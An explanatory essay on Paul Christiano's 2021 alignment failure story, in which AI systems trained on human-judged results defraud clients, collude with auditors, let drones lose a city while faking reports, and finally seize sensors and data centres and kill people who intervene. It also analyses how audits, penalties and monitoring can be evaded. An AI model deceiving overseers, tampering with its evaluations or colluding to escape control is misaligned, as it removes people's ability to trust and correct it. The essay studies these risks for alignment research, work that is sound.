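# Paul Christiano's 2021 story of AI systems that seize the sensors used to judge them

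## The story and the assumptions it makes

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, often use failure stories, which are short and fairly concrete accounts of how a future with powerful AI might go wrong. Paul Christiano posted one of these, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, in April 2021. In the story, machine learning systems, which developers train on data and feedback instead of programming rule by rule, do most of the economic and military work. People train these systems to produce results that people will judge to be good. The systems become extremely good at this, and eventually they take over the cameras, reports and records that people use to judge the results.

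Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. There he helped to introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to score well with the second. The machines in the story use a version of RLHF, so Christiano was writing about how a technique he had helped to develop might fail. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He is now a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

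Christiano wrote the story some months before he posted it, and a similar post by another researcher, Andrew Critch, reminded him to publish it. He called it the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories that many other people had helped to shape, and he expected to keep probing the parts that made no sense. The story fits his research approach at the time, which was to think of a training method that might produce aligned AI, then try to think of a plausible story in which that method goes badly wrong. One coherent story was enough for him to drop the method, because he wanted one that holds up in the worst case. Such a story has to be consistent with what we know about the world and about machine learning, but it doesn't have to be likely, and Christiano thought this one wasn't.

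### The plot

In the story, machine learning systems start to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Others design the factories and the robots in them, choose investments, advise the US military on what to buy, and build the next generation of machine learning systems. Investment grows rapidly, and the US government worries mainly that China's boom might go faster.

At first people can follow what the AI systems are doing. Later they can't, so they judge the systems by their results. Some systems cheat early on: an investment adviser, a factory and a fleet of military drones all produce good numbers that turn out to be false. People respond with penalties for any deception discovered later and with more cameras, audits and audits of the auditors, and these measures work. New rules also bring a threat from criminal drones under control, though nobody quite understands the rules.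 People grow richer and healthier while the automated economy moves far beyond their understanding, and any country that stopped alone would give up its military standing. Watchdog systems keep issuing warnings, but no one can tell which are real.

In the end the machines plant vulnerabilities in the sensors and destroy some of them. They seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with pictures of good news. They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene, and no report records any of this. The humans end up dead or powerless, although everything is perfect by the machines' standards.

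### Judging by results

The plot depends on people shifting from grading AI systems' plans by reading them to grading them by their results. At the start of the boom, engineers can still read a factory design and tell whether it is any good, so a system can train on their judgments. Later they no longer know what the factory's robots are doing or why. They can't weigh a design's loss of robustness against its cost savings, or say why one robot is better than another. Investment advice also becomes too hard to judge. The arguments come down to claims about where the whole economy will be in six months, and even the claims a person recognises, such as those about the price of electricity, are predictions whose grounds no person can follow.

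People fall back on judging the systems by results, such as whether the company pays its shareholders, consumers like the widgets, the cities survive the war game, and the balance in the account goes up. They train a system by giving it a high reward when the outcome looks good and a low one when it looks bad. This strengthens whatever behaviour earned the high reward, even if nobody understands that behaviour.

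People could refuse to use any plan they don't understand. Christiano has illustrated this choice with an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies the design with a physics argument people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do for them. If they have competitors, somebody else will approve it.

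Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes how people stop understanding the details. AI systems will have seen far more data about their domain than any human has, they think quickly, and there are a great many of them. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand its domain fairly well, so humans keep some understanding, but that work could also be automated. By October 2026 he was applying the point to AI research. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, and that people would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI.

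Training by results is more robust when people can revise their verdicts. After the early frauds, the people in the story stop treating a high balance as conclusive. If the fund later turns out to be a fraud, or somebody corrects the audit, the later verdict replaces the first and brings a heavy penalty. The systems therefore train on judgment in hindsight, meaning how people rate an outcome after they have seen all the reports, audits and recordings about it. This works better, and in the story it keeps working for a long time. It also teaches the systems to plan further ahead, since next year's audit can affect this year's score. And it makes the training depend entirely on the sensors, in the broad sense of whatever informs people's judgment, from cameras and logs to news and training data.

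### Intent, outer and inner alignment

Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly. In an interview on Filan's alignment podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), he defined intent alignment as an AI system trying to do what you want it to do. A system that is aligned in this sense can still make mistakes out of ignorance, and being very capable doesn't guarantee that a system is aligned. His usual example of a bad case is a system that wants a lot of paperclips in a world whose people want to flourish. The future is then some compromise between the two, and if the system is much more competent than the people, that future may be nearly all paperclips.

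Two further terms describe where training can go wrong. Outer alignment is how well the training objective matches what the designers want. Inner alignment is how well the trained system's goal matches the training objective.

Suppose a firm trains a system to run a warehouse, and rewards it whenever the camera over the shelves shows them tidy. The system learns to push loose boxes under the shelves, where the camera can't see them. This is an outer failure, because the objective was wrong. Now suppose the firm installs cameras that miss nothing, but every tidy shelf in training also happens to be full. A system that has learned to keep the shelves full will behave perfectly until the firm tries to clear out its stock. The objective was fine, but the system learned a different goal that happened to fit it, so this is an inner failure.

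In the discussion under the story, Christiano wrote that he had no precise definition of inner or outer alignment and thought both were even less well defined than intent alignment. He uses "outer alignment" for a step in methods that first build an objective accurately reflecting human preferences and then optimise it to produce an aligned system. For methods that aren't divided this way, he thinks the term doesn't apply or applies only vaguely.

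### The unaligned benchmark

The AI systems in the story roughly follow a recipe that Christiano wrote down in 2018 and calls the unaligned benchmark. It is a simple way to build a powerful AI, which he expects to work well but not to be aligned. He treats it as the method that alignment researchers have to compete with. The more a safe method underperforms the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety.

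The recipe has developers train three components side by side:

1. A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe (camera footage, say) given the actions it takes. It trains on the system's own record of past actions and observations, and improves by assigning higher probability to what actually happened.
2. A reward model learns to predict human ratings. People look at sequences of actions and predicted observations and score them, and the model learns to reproduce the scores. The system shows people the sequences that look most promising to it.
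3. A policy, which proposes actions, and a value function, which estimates how good a situation is, learn in the manner of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A tree search looks ahead through many possible sequences of actions, using the generative model to work out what would follow and the reward model to score it. Training then pulls the policy towards the best move the search found, and the value function towards the search's own estimate. Better networks make for a better search, which in turn gives the networks something better to learn from.

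When the system is in use, it runs the search again with the trained networks and acts on the result. Leaving aside a small discount on later rewards, and the fact that the system can adjust its actions as observations come in, it chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(o \mid a)}\big[\, r(a, o) \,\big]$$

where $a$ is a sequence of actions, $o$ the observations that follow, $p$ the generative model and $r$ the predicted human rating.

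This expression depends on the state of the world only through $o$. A system can therefore score highly either by making the world good, so that the cameras show good things, or by controlling what reaches the cameras. Christiano argues that the second will usually be easier once a system is capable enough, because far fewer constraints apply to a picture than to the world. Human raters might spot the tampering in the list of actions while the plans are simple. But an AI could, for example, quietly cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, and such plans would be hard to detect even in a system no cleverer than a person. The search makes this worse because it selects whatever scores highest, and a covert attack on the sensors scores very high.

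Christiano considered two other questions for the raters that might fix this, but both have problems. Raters could be asked whether humans remain in control in the predicted future, but they can only tell whether humans *appear* to be in control, and a system that benefits from the difference will exploit it. Or they could be asked whether the predicted future is good, but then they would have to judge, from a screen, an entire world in the far future, after many decisions that people have yet to make. Looking ahead to when the humans try to use their control, to see whether they get what they want, doesn't help much, because raters would again have to judge whether the outcome is good.

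Besides these problems with the objective, the benchmark has inner problems. A very large number of networks would score well in training, and many of them encode the wrong goals. Christiano expected training to yield a mixture of somewhat wrong goals and a desire to appear helpful because that is rewarded. He also warned that the reward model could assign absurdly high ratings to strange observations that no human ever rated, much as image classifiers go wrong on inputs built to fool them.

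The story's reward model is close to RLHF, which according to Geoffrey Hinton made it possible to release today's chatbots to the public. Christiano told BetaKit that RLHF is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point". The story's search over predicted camera footage looks less like current practice. In the closing notes, Christiano allows that AI could work totally differently, but thinks many variants would leave the basic plot intact, even ones with almost no learning. That seems right about the technical design, but the plot does need AI that performs well over long horizons. In the story, this ability makes AI indispensable to anyone who wants to stay competitive, and it lets a system carry out a plan that succeeds only much later.

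### "Correct" generalisation

How a system behaves in situations it never met in training depends on how it generalises. Christiano assumes that every system in the story generalises "correctly" (the quotation marks are his), and the whole plot depends on this assumption. In situations no trainer ever saw, each system keeps trying to make things look good to human judgment, even when that judgment is aided by audits and AI assistants. The assumption removes the benchmark's inner alignment problems, so the failure comes from the objective alone.

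The story stays oddly calm for years, largely because the AI systems want only good reports and get them by preventing the problems that would lead to bad ones. Each new camera makes them behave better. The failure comes late and all at once, when faking the entire record becomes easier than actually preventing the problems. Systems that had unrelated goals and behaved well only to gain power would not need to touch the sensors, and Christiano thinks they would usually cause a failure at a somewhat earlier stage.

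Christiano put "(outer)" in the title to flag this assumption for readers who know the term, and told Critch to ignore the word if it meant nothing to him. He didn't want to claim that the story's machines come from a method with a clean outer part and inner part, since most possible systems wouldn't. He called the assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story, because he saw a pretty good chance that a system trained to get outcomes that look good to people would be trying to do something quite different. He added that some researchers, for instance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would find this particular failure very implausible for the same reason.

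Christiano left treachery out of the story partly because he cares about the outer alignment problem in particular and partly because the story is simpler without it. He also thought the two dangers were linked. He argued that people will deploy many AI systems to anticipate and prevent treachery by other systems, and that if people understood events well enough to survive the failure in this story, they would probably understand them well enough to avoid being betrayed. He allowed for exceptions, such as a cascade of failures across many systems at once.

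### How likely Christiano thought it was

Christiano warns at the start that alignment is somewhat harder in the story than he expected, that society handles AI more competently, and that the outcome is worse. Inner alignment is also a surprisingly small problem. He put the story at "maybe" the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, which I take to mean that 10 to 20% of the futures he could imagine would be at least that extreme in the same direction.

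Christiano's percentiles don't determine the joint chance of the story's three conditions, because the axes aren't independent and he gave no figures for how they are related. Hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, and a competent society makes it less likely. If the axes were independent, three chances of 10 to 20% would give a joint chance of 0.1% to 0.8%, and a fourth axis for inner alignment would lower it further. If the three conditions always occurred together, the joint chance would be 10 to 20%, and if they excluded one another it would be zero.

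Even a correct joint probability would only give the chance of a future at least as extreme as the story on every axis, which is neither the chance of this plot nor the chance of losing control to AI. A less competent society would do worse than the one in the story, and Christiano was a bit sceptical that ours would be so competent and unified. He thought there was a likely family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and stealing all over the place while the mechanisms for correcting them break down. Those futures also end badly, but the joint probability leaves them out.

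A reader asked why the outcome was worse than Christiano expected, given that the story is optimistic about both society and inner alignment. He replied that he expected people to have a long time to work on these problems, at least as measured by the amount of thinking that gets done, and to make much more progress than they do in the story. In the story, about three years pass between a world that is "kind of weird" and runaway growth, while he guessed it would take anywhere from 3 to 30. The story also leaves out the huge amount of alignment work, much of it by AI assistants, that he thought would be going on.

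Christiano has also estimated the overall danger directly. These estimates happen to use the same numbers as the percentiles but are unrelated to them. He told Filan in December 2021 that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20% worse in expectation, counting the chance that all goes well. Since he put the loss from a maximal failure at close to 100%, his probability for such a failure can't have been much above 10 or 20%. *La sicurezza dell'IA finisce nelle mani della persona giusta (negli USA)*, from Tom's Hardware Italia, quotes him on the podcast Bankless giving a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover, and perhaps a 50% chance of disaster soon after AI reaches human level.

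Christiano's estimates have become more urgent since 2021, when he gave about a 25% chance that within 20 years AI would do most of what humans do, much faster than they can. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he told a Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months. He also now stresses a different mechanism. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* describes his concern that reinforcement learning could push AI agents to seek power and conceal what they do while pursuing goals of their own. This is closer to the treachery he left out of the 2021 story than to systems that only try to make the reports look good.

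## The investment adviser, the factory audit and the war game

Three AI systems cheat early in Christiano's story, while people still understand the economy well enough to find out.

An investment adviser buys its client into a Ponzi scheme, a fund that reports profits it hasn't made and pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The adviser's training rewarded it for raising the number in the client's account, and the number rose, but the client wanted money to spend. A hypothetical fund that receives 100, invests none of it and reports a 20% gain every year would show about 249 after five years while still holding 100, enough to pay only about 40% of what it owes. Nobody finds out until enough investors ask for their money. In the story, the client tries to withdraw and can't. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, but people with bad advisers still lose a lot. In his 2019 post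 *What failure looks like*, Christiano had already contrasted wealth on paper, which is easy to measure, with effective control over resources, which is hard to measure.

The factory's owners judge it by a quarterly report, and auditors value its output for that report. The factory colludes with the auditors, and its fourth-quarter report shows a great result that corresponds to no revenue. The owners wanted revenue but measured the auditors' opinion, which was easier for the factory to change. Christiano doesn't describe the deal. In his story, AI systems do some of the audits, while other auditors have offices and email accounts, so the deal could have been anything from a bribe to an arrangement between two programs that both score better when the report is good.

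In the war game, drones defend a city, and people judge the defence by the communications coming out of it. The drones let their opponents take the city as long as the opponents corrupt those communications so that everything looks great, which earns the drones a high score. The two sides need no explicit agreement. Drones that fight hard against attackers who leave the cameras alone, but give way to attackers who fake the pictures, would score well over many games, and training would reinforce this behaviour. The story ends with the same manoeuvre on a larger scale.

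### Why these aren't honest mistakes

An adviser could also put money into a Ponzi scheme because the scheme fooled it. That would make it a bad adviser, but not a misaligned one by the test Christiano gave in the discussion under the story. When Critch asked him to pick a machine and explain why it was misaligned, Christiano answered that the systems take concrete actions that they can easily tell are contrary to what their operators want. The systems behind the Ponzi scheme and the false earnings report understand that customers will be unhappy when they find out several months later, and they go ahead anyway.

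People can also use the test to trace the fault to particular components. Many AI systems may help to manage one portfolio, but hiding a Ponzi scheme takes many small actions, and a person or system has to choose each action because it helps hide the scheme. In Christiano's example, a system that prepares financial statements considers many possible statements, predicts the consequences of each, and picks one that deflects the auditor's attention, although it can predict that the user would object. He argues that people could therefore prevent the outcome by changing the motives of individual components. In the story they don't, because the training method is useful despite its faults and nobody has an equally useful one that produces aligned systems.

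Another commenter objected that stories like this always assume an AI too dumb to tell a measurement from the thing measured. Christiano replied that the systems in his story understand the difference clearly. He asked whether humans are like drug addicts because they want play, love and friendship, even though they know these are mediocre stand-ins for having many descendants. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people who learn this don't usually reorganise their lives around having more children. An adviser trained on account balances could likewise know exactly what its client wants and still pursue a higher balance.

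### The repairs

In the story, these early problems aren't hard to fix. People now train the adviser and the factory's AI on judgments made in hindsight, with a heavy penalty for any fraud that comes to light. Commanders use satellites and other indicators as well as communications from the city.

Judgment in hindsight works by changing past rewards. Suppose the adviser buys into the fund in March and receives a reward of 20 because the balance rose. In October regulators expose the fund. The developers change the March reward from 20 to −100 and run the training update again, which makes such purchases less likely. If they do this every time, the reward that counts for any action is the one that remains after all corrections. The adviser therefore has less reason to exploit its current client, and it learns to treat this quarter's figures as an early sign of its final reward.

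People also make the evidence harder to fake. They audit the auditors, and they have AI systems predict the readings of many sensors so that a reading that doesn't fit the others stands out. If someone threatens an auditor, the cameras in the auditor's office or the recordings of email traffic will show it, and if someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can see the same place. Prediction can also stop a fraud before it starts. If a system built on the unaligned benchmark considers a plan that involves threatening an auditor, the predicted footage will show the threat and the plan will score badly.

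For a long time this works. The systems have enough data about fraud to understand the concept and apply it to schemes nobody has tried. People still know roughly where trouble would come from, so they know where to put the cameras. As long as they do, running an honest factory is easier than fooling the cameras, two layers of auditors and next year's regulators. People remember that a sloppily trained system will immediately betray its owner for a good training reward, so nobody deploys one any more.

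Christiano described the Ponzi scheme and the false report as examples of a broad class of warning shots, which aren't very destructive but give people a justification for deploying systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research is less optimistic about how much people would respond to misbehaviour by systems whose motives lean towards whatever training selects for, such as reward. It expects people to notice the misbehaviour at first, but thinks it might never be incriminating enough to make anyone much more careful. The people in Christiano's story do respond to the warnings, which is part of what he meant by saying that society handles AI more competently there than he expected.

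### What the penalties teach

In the corrected training data, the frauds that people found have a penalty, but the ones nobody found still have their full reward. So the rule that best fits the data is to avoid whatever people will later recognise as fraud, which isn't quite the same as avoiding fraud.

An illustrative example shows how far penalties can close the gap. Suppose an honest fund earns the adviser a reward of 7. A disguised fraud earns 20 if nobody ever finds it and −100 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is $p$, the fraud earns on average

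$$20(1-p) - 100p = 20 - 120p$$

This is more than 7 whenever $p$ is below 13/120, or about 10.8%. If the developers raise the penalty to 1,000, the average becomes $20 - 1{,}020p$, which is more than 7 only when $p$ is below about 1.3%. They would need a penalty of about 13,000 to deter a fraud that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered. A fraud that can't be discovered earns 20 whatever the penalty is.

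Large penalties can also deter honest advisers, because audits make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse an honest fund 1% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the honest fund still earns about 5.9 on average. With a penalty of 1,000, it earns about −3.1, so the adviser does better by leaving the client's money in cash. Developers therefore can't simply keep raising the penalty. They need more accurate audits, which again depend on the sensors.

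The example assumes an adviser that already maximises its expected reward. Training might instead produce an adviser that learned from the penalties that fraud is wrong, and this adviser would stay honest even when $p$ is zero. Christiano rules out this possibility by assuming "correct" generalisation. The assumption has some support, because an honest adviser gives up 13 points each time it passes over an undetectable fraud, so training pushes it towards fraud whenever such chances come up. But the push is weak if these chances are rare, as they should be while people understand the economy and the cameras are good. Honest habits might therefore have time to form before undetectable frauds become common. I think this is one of the better reasons to doubt that events would unfold as the story describes.

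It would be hard to tell from outside which kind of adviser one had. In her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra argues that if safety work succeeds, researchers will train out each unintended behaviour, similar behaviour won't recur, and eventually they will stop finding any. They will see the same thing if models have learned to anticipate the safety tests and conform to them. Penalising the warning signs would then mostly select for models that wait, and people who worry about a takeover and people who don't could cite the same evidence for years. Christiano similarly warned in *What failure looks like* that a society good at stopping small failures early may get no medium-sized warnings.

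### Why people can't just order better sensors

In the story, people have AI systems build better ways of checking, and this doesn't save them. According to Christiano, people can use the sensors they have to build new ones, but every new sensor must still do well on some metric that people can already measure.

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a better security camera. Somebody has to score the designs, perhaps by staging a hundred burglaries and counting how many each camera records. The winner will be very good at recording staged burglaries. But if there is a kind of intrusion that nobody thought to stage, a camera that misses it gets the same score as one that catches it, until a person thinks of the intrusion and adds it to the test. Christiano concludes that people extend what they can check only by recognising good new ideas and anticipating problems, and that this is slow. By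 the end of the story it is hopelessly slow compared with the automated economy.

His earlier *What failure looks like* made the same argument in terms of goals. For a while people can spot a bad proxy, improve it and add ad hoc restrictions. As the system grows more complex, that job becomes too hard for people to reason through and requires its own trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period.

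This seems right to me about what selection can do, but a bit too strong about sensors. A satellite launched to count tanks will also photograph a fire, and a telescope shows objects its maker never imagined. When people understand how an instrument works, they can use it to detect things that nobody thought to test for. So early in the story, simply having a variety of sensors should help people catch frauds they didn't foresee. The argument applies fully once machines design the instruments on principles that people don't follow, because then people have only the test scores to go on. An AI system could also propose worrying cases that people hadn't thought of, and people would only need to recognise that they were real, although in the story they eventually lose that ability too.

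Some commenters doubted that things would get so opaque. One wrote that technology is already complex, yet somebody understands each layer, and that reports would still measure what a design delivers for its cost. He thought careful engineering and auditing systems built to find true discrepancies could make lying a risk rather than an inevitability. Another argued that a car is just a box with wheels and an engine, so an AI designer has few ways to hide a machine gun in the steering wheel, especially if independent suppliers make the parts. Someone replied that the designer is more likely to remove a structural part because no collision test requires it, and people then die in crashes that a more conservative car would have let them survive. The reply added that companies with human designers already have this problem, and that with AI they could add the missing test and have a new design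 in prototyping the same week.

Christiano agreed that the key question was whether people would still understand each layer. He accepted that reports about outcomes are a kind of understanding, but said it was the kind that scared him. He thought it would be hard to learn about systemic risks from such reports, and that suppressing near-misses may just turn them into catastrophes. The penalty example shows how that could happen, since penalties remove the frauds that are discovered and leave the rest. By contrast, these methods handle the missing car part well, because the deaths show up in accident statistics that the designer doesn't control.

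### When extra checks help

Extra sensors help most when they fail independently. In the example with a penalty of 100, fraud earns less on average than the honest fund once the chance of discovery passes 10.8%. If each check finds the fraud 5% of the time, one check isn't enough to deter it, and neither are two independent checks, which find it 9.75% of the time. Three find it about 14% of the time, and the fraud then earns about 2.9 on average against the honest fund's 7. A hundred independent checks would find it more than 99% of the time. But if all hundred are cameras that feed one recorder, a fraudster who can alter the recorder can defeat them all at once. The same problem arises, less visibly, if one firm made all the cameras or one model interprets all the footage.

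Surprise audits help against frauds that take preparation. A warehouse can't push its loose boxes under the shelves in time if it doesn't know when the inspector is coming. Auditing a random 2% of funds is enough to deter fraud if an audit always finds it and the penalty is 1,000. If an audit finds the fraud only one time in ten, auditors have to visit about 13% of funds. At that detection rate, a penalty of 100 wouldn't deter fraud even if they visited every fund. Surprise therefore reduces the number of audits a good auditor needs to do, but it doesn't help an auditor who wouldn't recognise the fraud on sight.

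Systems that audit the auditors might also collude with them, as the auditors did with the factory. Redwood Research sees some reason for optimism, suggesting that systems that care only about reward on their current task might be less likely to collude, since one action gains nothing from the success of most others. An auditing system of this kind would gain nothing by covering for the factory, unless a good factory report also raised its own score. Developers can avoid that by rewarding the auditor according to whether a later audit confirms its findings. But somebody still has to judge the last audit, and in the story that is a person looking at a report. Cotra describes training copies of a model to point out each other's lies and manipulation as an important family of strategies, but warns that all of them seem to need significant caution.

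Delaying judgment works best against frauds that eventually fail on their own. A Ponzi scheme fails as soon as investors withdraw more than the fund holds, so a client who waits long enough before judging it will probably see it collapse. Some experimental evidence also supports delay. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) argue that RLHF can cause severe misalignment because raters judge an answer by predicting its consequences, and the answer itself can sway the prediction. Raters then end up rewarding the model for sounding helpful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it.

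Liang and colleagues propose showing raters a plausible simulation of what would happen next before asking for a rating. They prove that judging after seeing outcomes weakens the distortion, even when the simulation comes from the AI's own model of the world. They also trained models on a single task, some with ordinary feedback and some with hindsight feedback, and compared them on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TrustLLM, which test truthfulness, made-up content and general trustworthiness. The misalignment from ordinary feedback persisted on these benchmarks, while the models trained with hindsight consistently did better than the baselines.

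This is good evidence for the kind of repair that people make after the Ponzi scheme, and simulation removes the main practical drawback of delay, which is that an adviser can't learn from March's mistake until October. The method separates the rating from predictions that the AI may have swayed, but it doesn't stop an AI from corrupting the outcomes people see afterwards, which is how the drones in the war game cheat. More time wouldn't have helped the commanders if every later message from the city had also been false.

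### The comparison with 2007–2008

One commenter wrote that the story reminded him of the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. People knew they didn't fully understand complex financial products that referred to other such products, and even the specialists admitted it, but everyone was making so much money that nobody cared. He thought the story would read about the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI".

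*Complex Financial Products*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the collateralised debt obligation as an example of such a product. A bank pools many home mortgages, and investors buy rights to a share of what the homeowners pay. The bank promises to pay some investors before others, so their share should be safer than the loans behind it. Most investors couldn't examine thousands of mortgages, so they relied on rating agencies, which gave many mortgage-backed securities their top grade, triple A. The banks selling the securities paid for the ratings, an arrangement much like that between the factory and its auditors. Miller, Zhang and Rastapana, in *A Comedy of Errors*, report that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller saw these grades as further evidence of distorted incentives rather than proof of quality, while other observers blame financial innovation.

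Like the cameras, the loans in these products could fail together. A pool protects investors because one default matters little as long as the other borrowers keep paying, so the price should depend heavily on how likely borrowers are to default together. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, the pricing models generally used a single default probability for all loans and a single correlation between defaults, and the banks underpriced the risk. An academic told a British science minister that investors won't buy a complex product if they are uncertain of its risks. That gives sellers good reason to prefer a single figure stated with confidence.

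The comparison fits the early frauds much better than the end of the story. Rating agencies didn't control whether homeowners paid, so the truth got out fairly quickly. According to Econlib, US home sales began to slow in late 2006, and several large lenders that specialised in risky mortgages went bankrupt early in 2007. By the spring of 2008, some of the Wall Street investment banks behind the securities were visibly in trouble. Investors found out that they had lost money, whereas in Christiano's story machines eventually build and run the systems that would record a missed payment.

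## The drones, the boom and why nobody stops

In Christiano's story, once people have the early frauds under control, the next danger comes from drones. They fly everywhere the law allows, and eventually a drone can do serious harm without anyone being able to trace it to a person or company that a court could hold responsible. Every city then needs automated defences. Drones steal, kidnap and extort in cities where these are missing or sloppy.

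Christiano adds that it never gets quite that terrifying, because people see the danger coming and try very hard to fix it. They adopt regulations that make attacks easier to attribute. Cities fill with cameras, the book-keeping becomes complicated, and eventually there are complete inventories of everyone who could build a killer drone. If a drone damages a city, somebody is liable, and people end up pretty safe.

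Judging in hindsight wouldn't have solved this problem by itself. It worked with the investment adviser because the client who lost money also rated the adviser. A drone that robs a stranger may be doing exactly what its owner wants, and the stranger doesn't rate it. Some outside rule has to make the owner bear the stranger's loss, and whatever the owner's systems train on has to reflect that loss.

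### How harm reaches the reward

In Christiano's words, the harm has in effect been "propagated back into the reward function for every AI in the world". Engineers don't have to write a clause about kidnapping into every system for this to happen, because the harm can reach the systems as a financial cost.

Suppose a workshop earns 30 on each drone it sells to an anonymous buyer, and one such buyer in twenty uses the drone for extortion that costs the victims 1,000. While nobody can trace drones, the AI that runs the workshop's sales learns to make more of these sales. Under the new rules, records link each drone to the workshop, and a court makes the workshop pay for the harm. An anonymous sale now earns 30 − 1,000/20 = −20 on average. The AI still trains on profit, but it learns to turn anonymous buyers away, although it may never have processed any text about extortion. Similarly, a bank's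 lending system that loses money when workshops go bankrupt will learn to check who the workshops' customers are.

Economists call this internalising an externality, which means making people pay the costs they impose on strangers. It only works if the workshop can pay. A workshop that owns just 200 can't lose more than that, so the average sale earns 30 − 200/20 = 20 and selling to extortionists is profitable again. Deposits fix this, and Christiano mentioned them in the comments. He would want some legal liability or deposit behind every physical system he dealt with, and enough monitoring to be confident that the owner would pay.

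One rule of this kind can deter harm by millions of systems whose designers never thought about drones. But a system's reward only changes when the records identify it as the cause of a harm. If nobody traces the harm, the system keeps its full reward, as it would after an undiscovered fraud.

### Rules that work and that nobody understands

People don't really understand how the regulations or the surveillance work. They know there are more cameras and that they themselves are safe. Other AI systems build, maintain and keep upgrading the machinery, which comes to depend on complicated relations between autonomous corporations, automated regulators and automated police. Treaties between states become similarly hard to understand. People can tell that the treaties at least partly work, because nobody is dying, but they don't know what the treaties really do. Academics study them much as biologists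 study an organism, and sometimes suggest a small improvement.

A reader asked how anybody could tell that nobody was dying, since he already depended on his news sources and horrible things might be happening all over the world. At this stage of the story, each person can check a small part of the record directly, because they don't need the news to learn that drones have kidnapped a neighbour. But they couldn't learn this way about a weapons factory in an empty region.

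Doctors could trust aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because patients got better and the drug didn't change in response to how doctors tested it. In the story, machines rewrite the rules and keep the versions under which no trouble gets reported. A long safety record therefore supports the claim that the rules prevent reports of trouble, which is weaker than the claim that they prevent trouble.

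People also lose the ability to change the rules themselves. Suppose that under the book-keeping rules, every workshop pays a small fee for buying one kind of bearing. The fee might stop a gang from assembling killer drones, or it might be left over from an older rule. A city that wants to drop it can ask the system that wrote it, or drop it and see what happens. But when thousands of such rules interact, the city can't learn much from dropping one, because it can't tell which change caused which result.

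The way people choose new rules makes this worse. In the story, regulations don't significantly reduce American competitiveness, because people can tell in advance which proposals would and strongly prefer those that wouldn't. This favors adding ten thousand more cameras with automated monitoring over requiring a person to understand each new factory before it opens, which would hurt competitiveness because people are slow. Christiano doesn't say so, but after many rounds of this, the remaining rules will tend to be the ones that need no human understanding.

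### The boom

Meanwhile, society in the story seems to be changing for the better for everyone, for the first time in a while. Nobody is poor or oppressed. Builders put up huge numbers of beautiful new homes, people use great products, and they are better educated, healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Most of them stay well clear of the automated economy. Some people still complain, and Christiano agrees that the situation is objectively scary, but it isn't clear what the harm is as long as things stay on track.

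These gains are real for most of the story. Preventing problems is still the easiest way to get good reports, so the machines prevent them. The argument depends on the gains being real, because people would notice if their homes and health were fake from the start.

Governments usually withdraw a drug or ground an aircraft after some measurement gets worse, but during the boom none does. Anyone who wants to stop has to argue that the machines protecting people act only to produce good reports, which no instrument shows. That argument was just as sound in the year when the machines worked perfectly, so it looks like a prediction that keeps failing.

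The machines' forecasts can't settle whether to shut them down either, even if every forecast is accurate. The forecasts for a shutdown show closed factories, poorer people and a stronger rival. Without a shutdown, they show what the cameras will record, which will be good news even after the machines have taken control of the cameras, so a government that compares the two will always choose to continue.

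### Stopping alone and stopping together

At one point in the story, people still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down, scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would be accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would follow if China didn't stop too. Christiano compares the situation to a train that is already too fast to jump off and accelerates every month. Later, people can no longer stop and are resigned to seeing what happens.

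One commenter suggested that this was the time to have AI negotiators broker an international agreement to halt development until people understood the technology better, with AI-designed systems for surveillance and enforcement. He asked whether anything made that infeasible. Christiano didn't think so. He said it wasn't the intervention he was most focused on, but that it might be the easiest way to avoid this failure.

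A simple game shows what the negotiators would have to achieve. Suppose two countries each get 10 if both stop and 4 if both race, and a country that stops alone gets 0. Everything then depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If it gets 8, which is less than it gets from a joint halt, a country that puts probability $q$ on its rival stopping should stop too whenever

$$10q > 8q + 4(1-q)$$

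which means whenever $q$ is above two thirds. The negotiators' job in this case is mostly to build confidence. If racing alone is worth 12, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and confidence doesn't help.

Inspections can make a halt work in the second case. Suppose inspectors catch a secret programme with probability $d$, early enough that the other side resumes and both end up with 4. Cheating on a rival who has stopped is then worth $12 - 8d$ on average, which is less than 10 once $d$ is above one quarter. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating. The numbers are invented, but the example gives some reason to think a halt doesn't need perfect verification, so Christiano's answer to the commenter looks reasonable.

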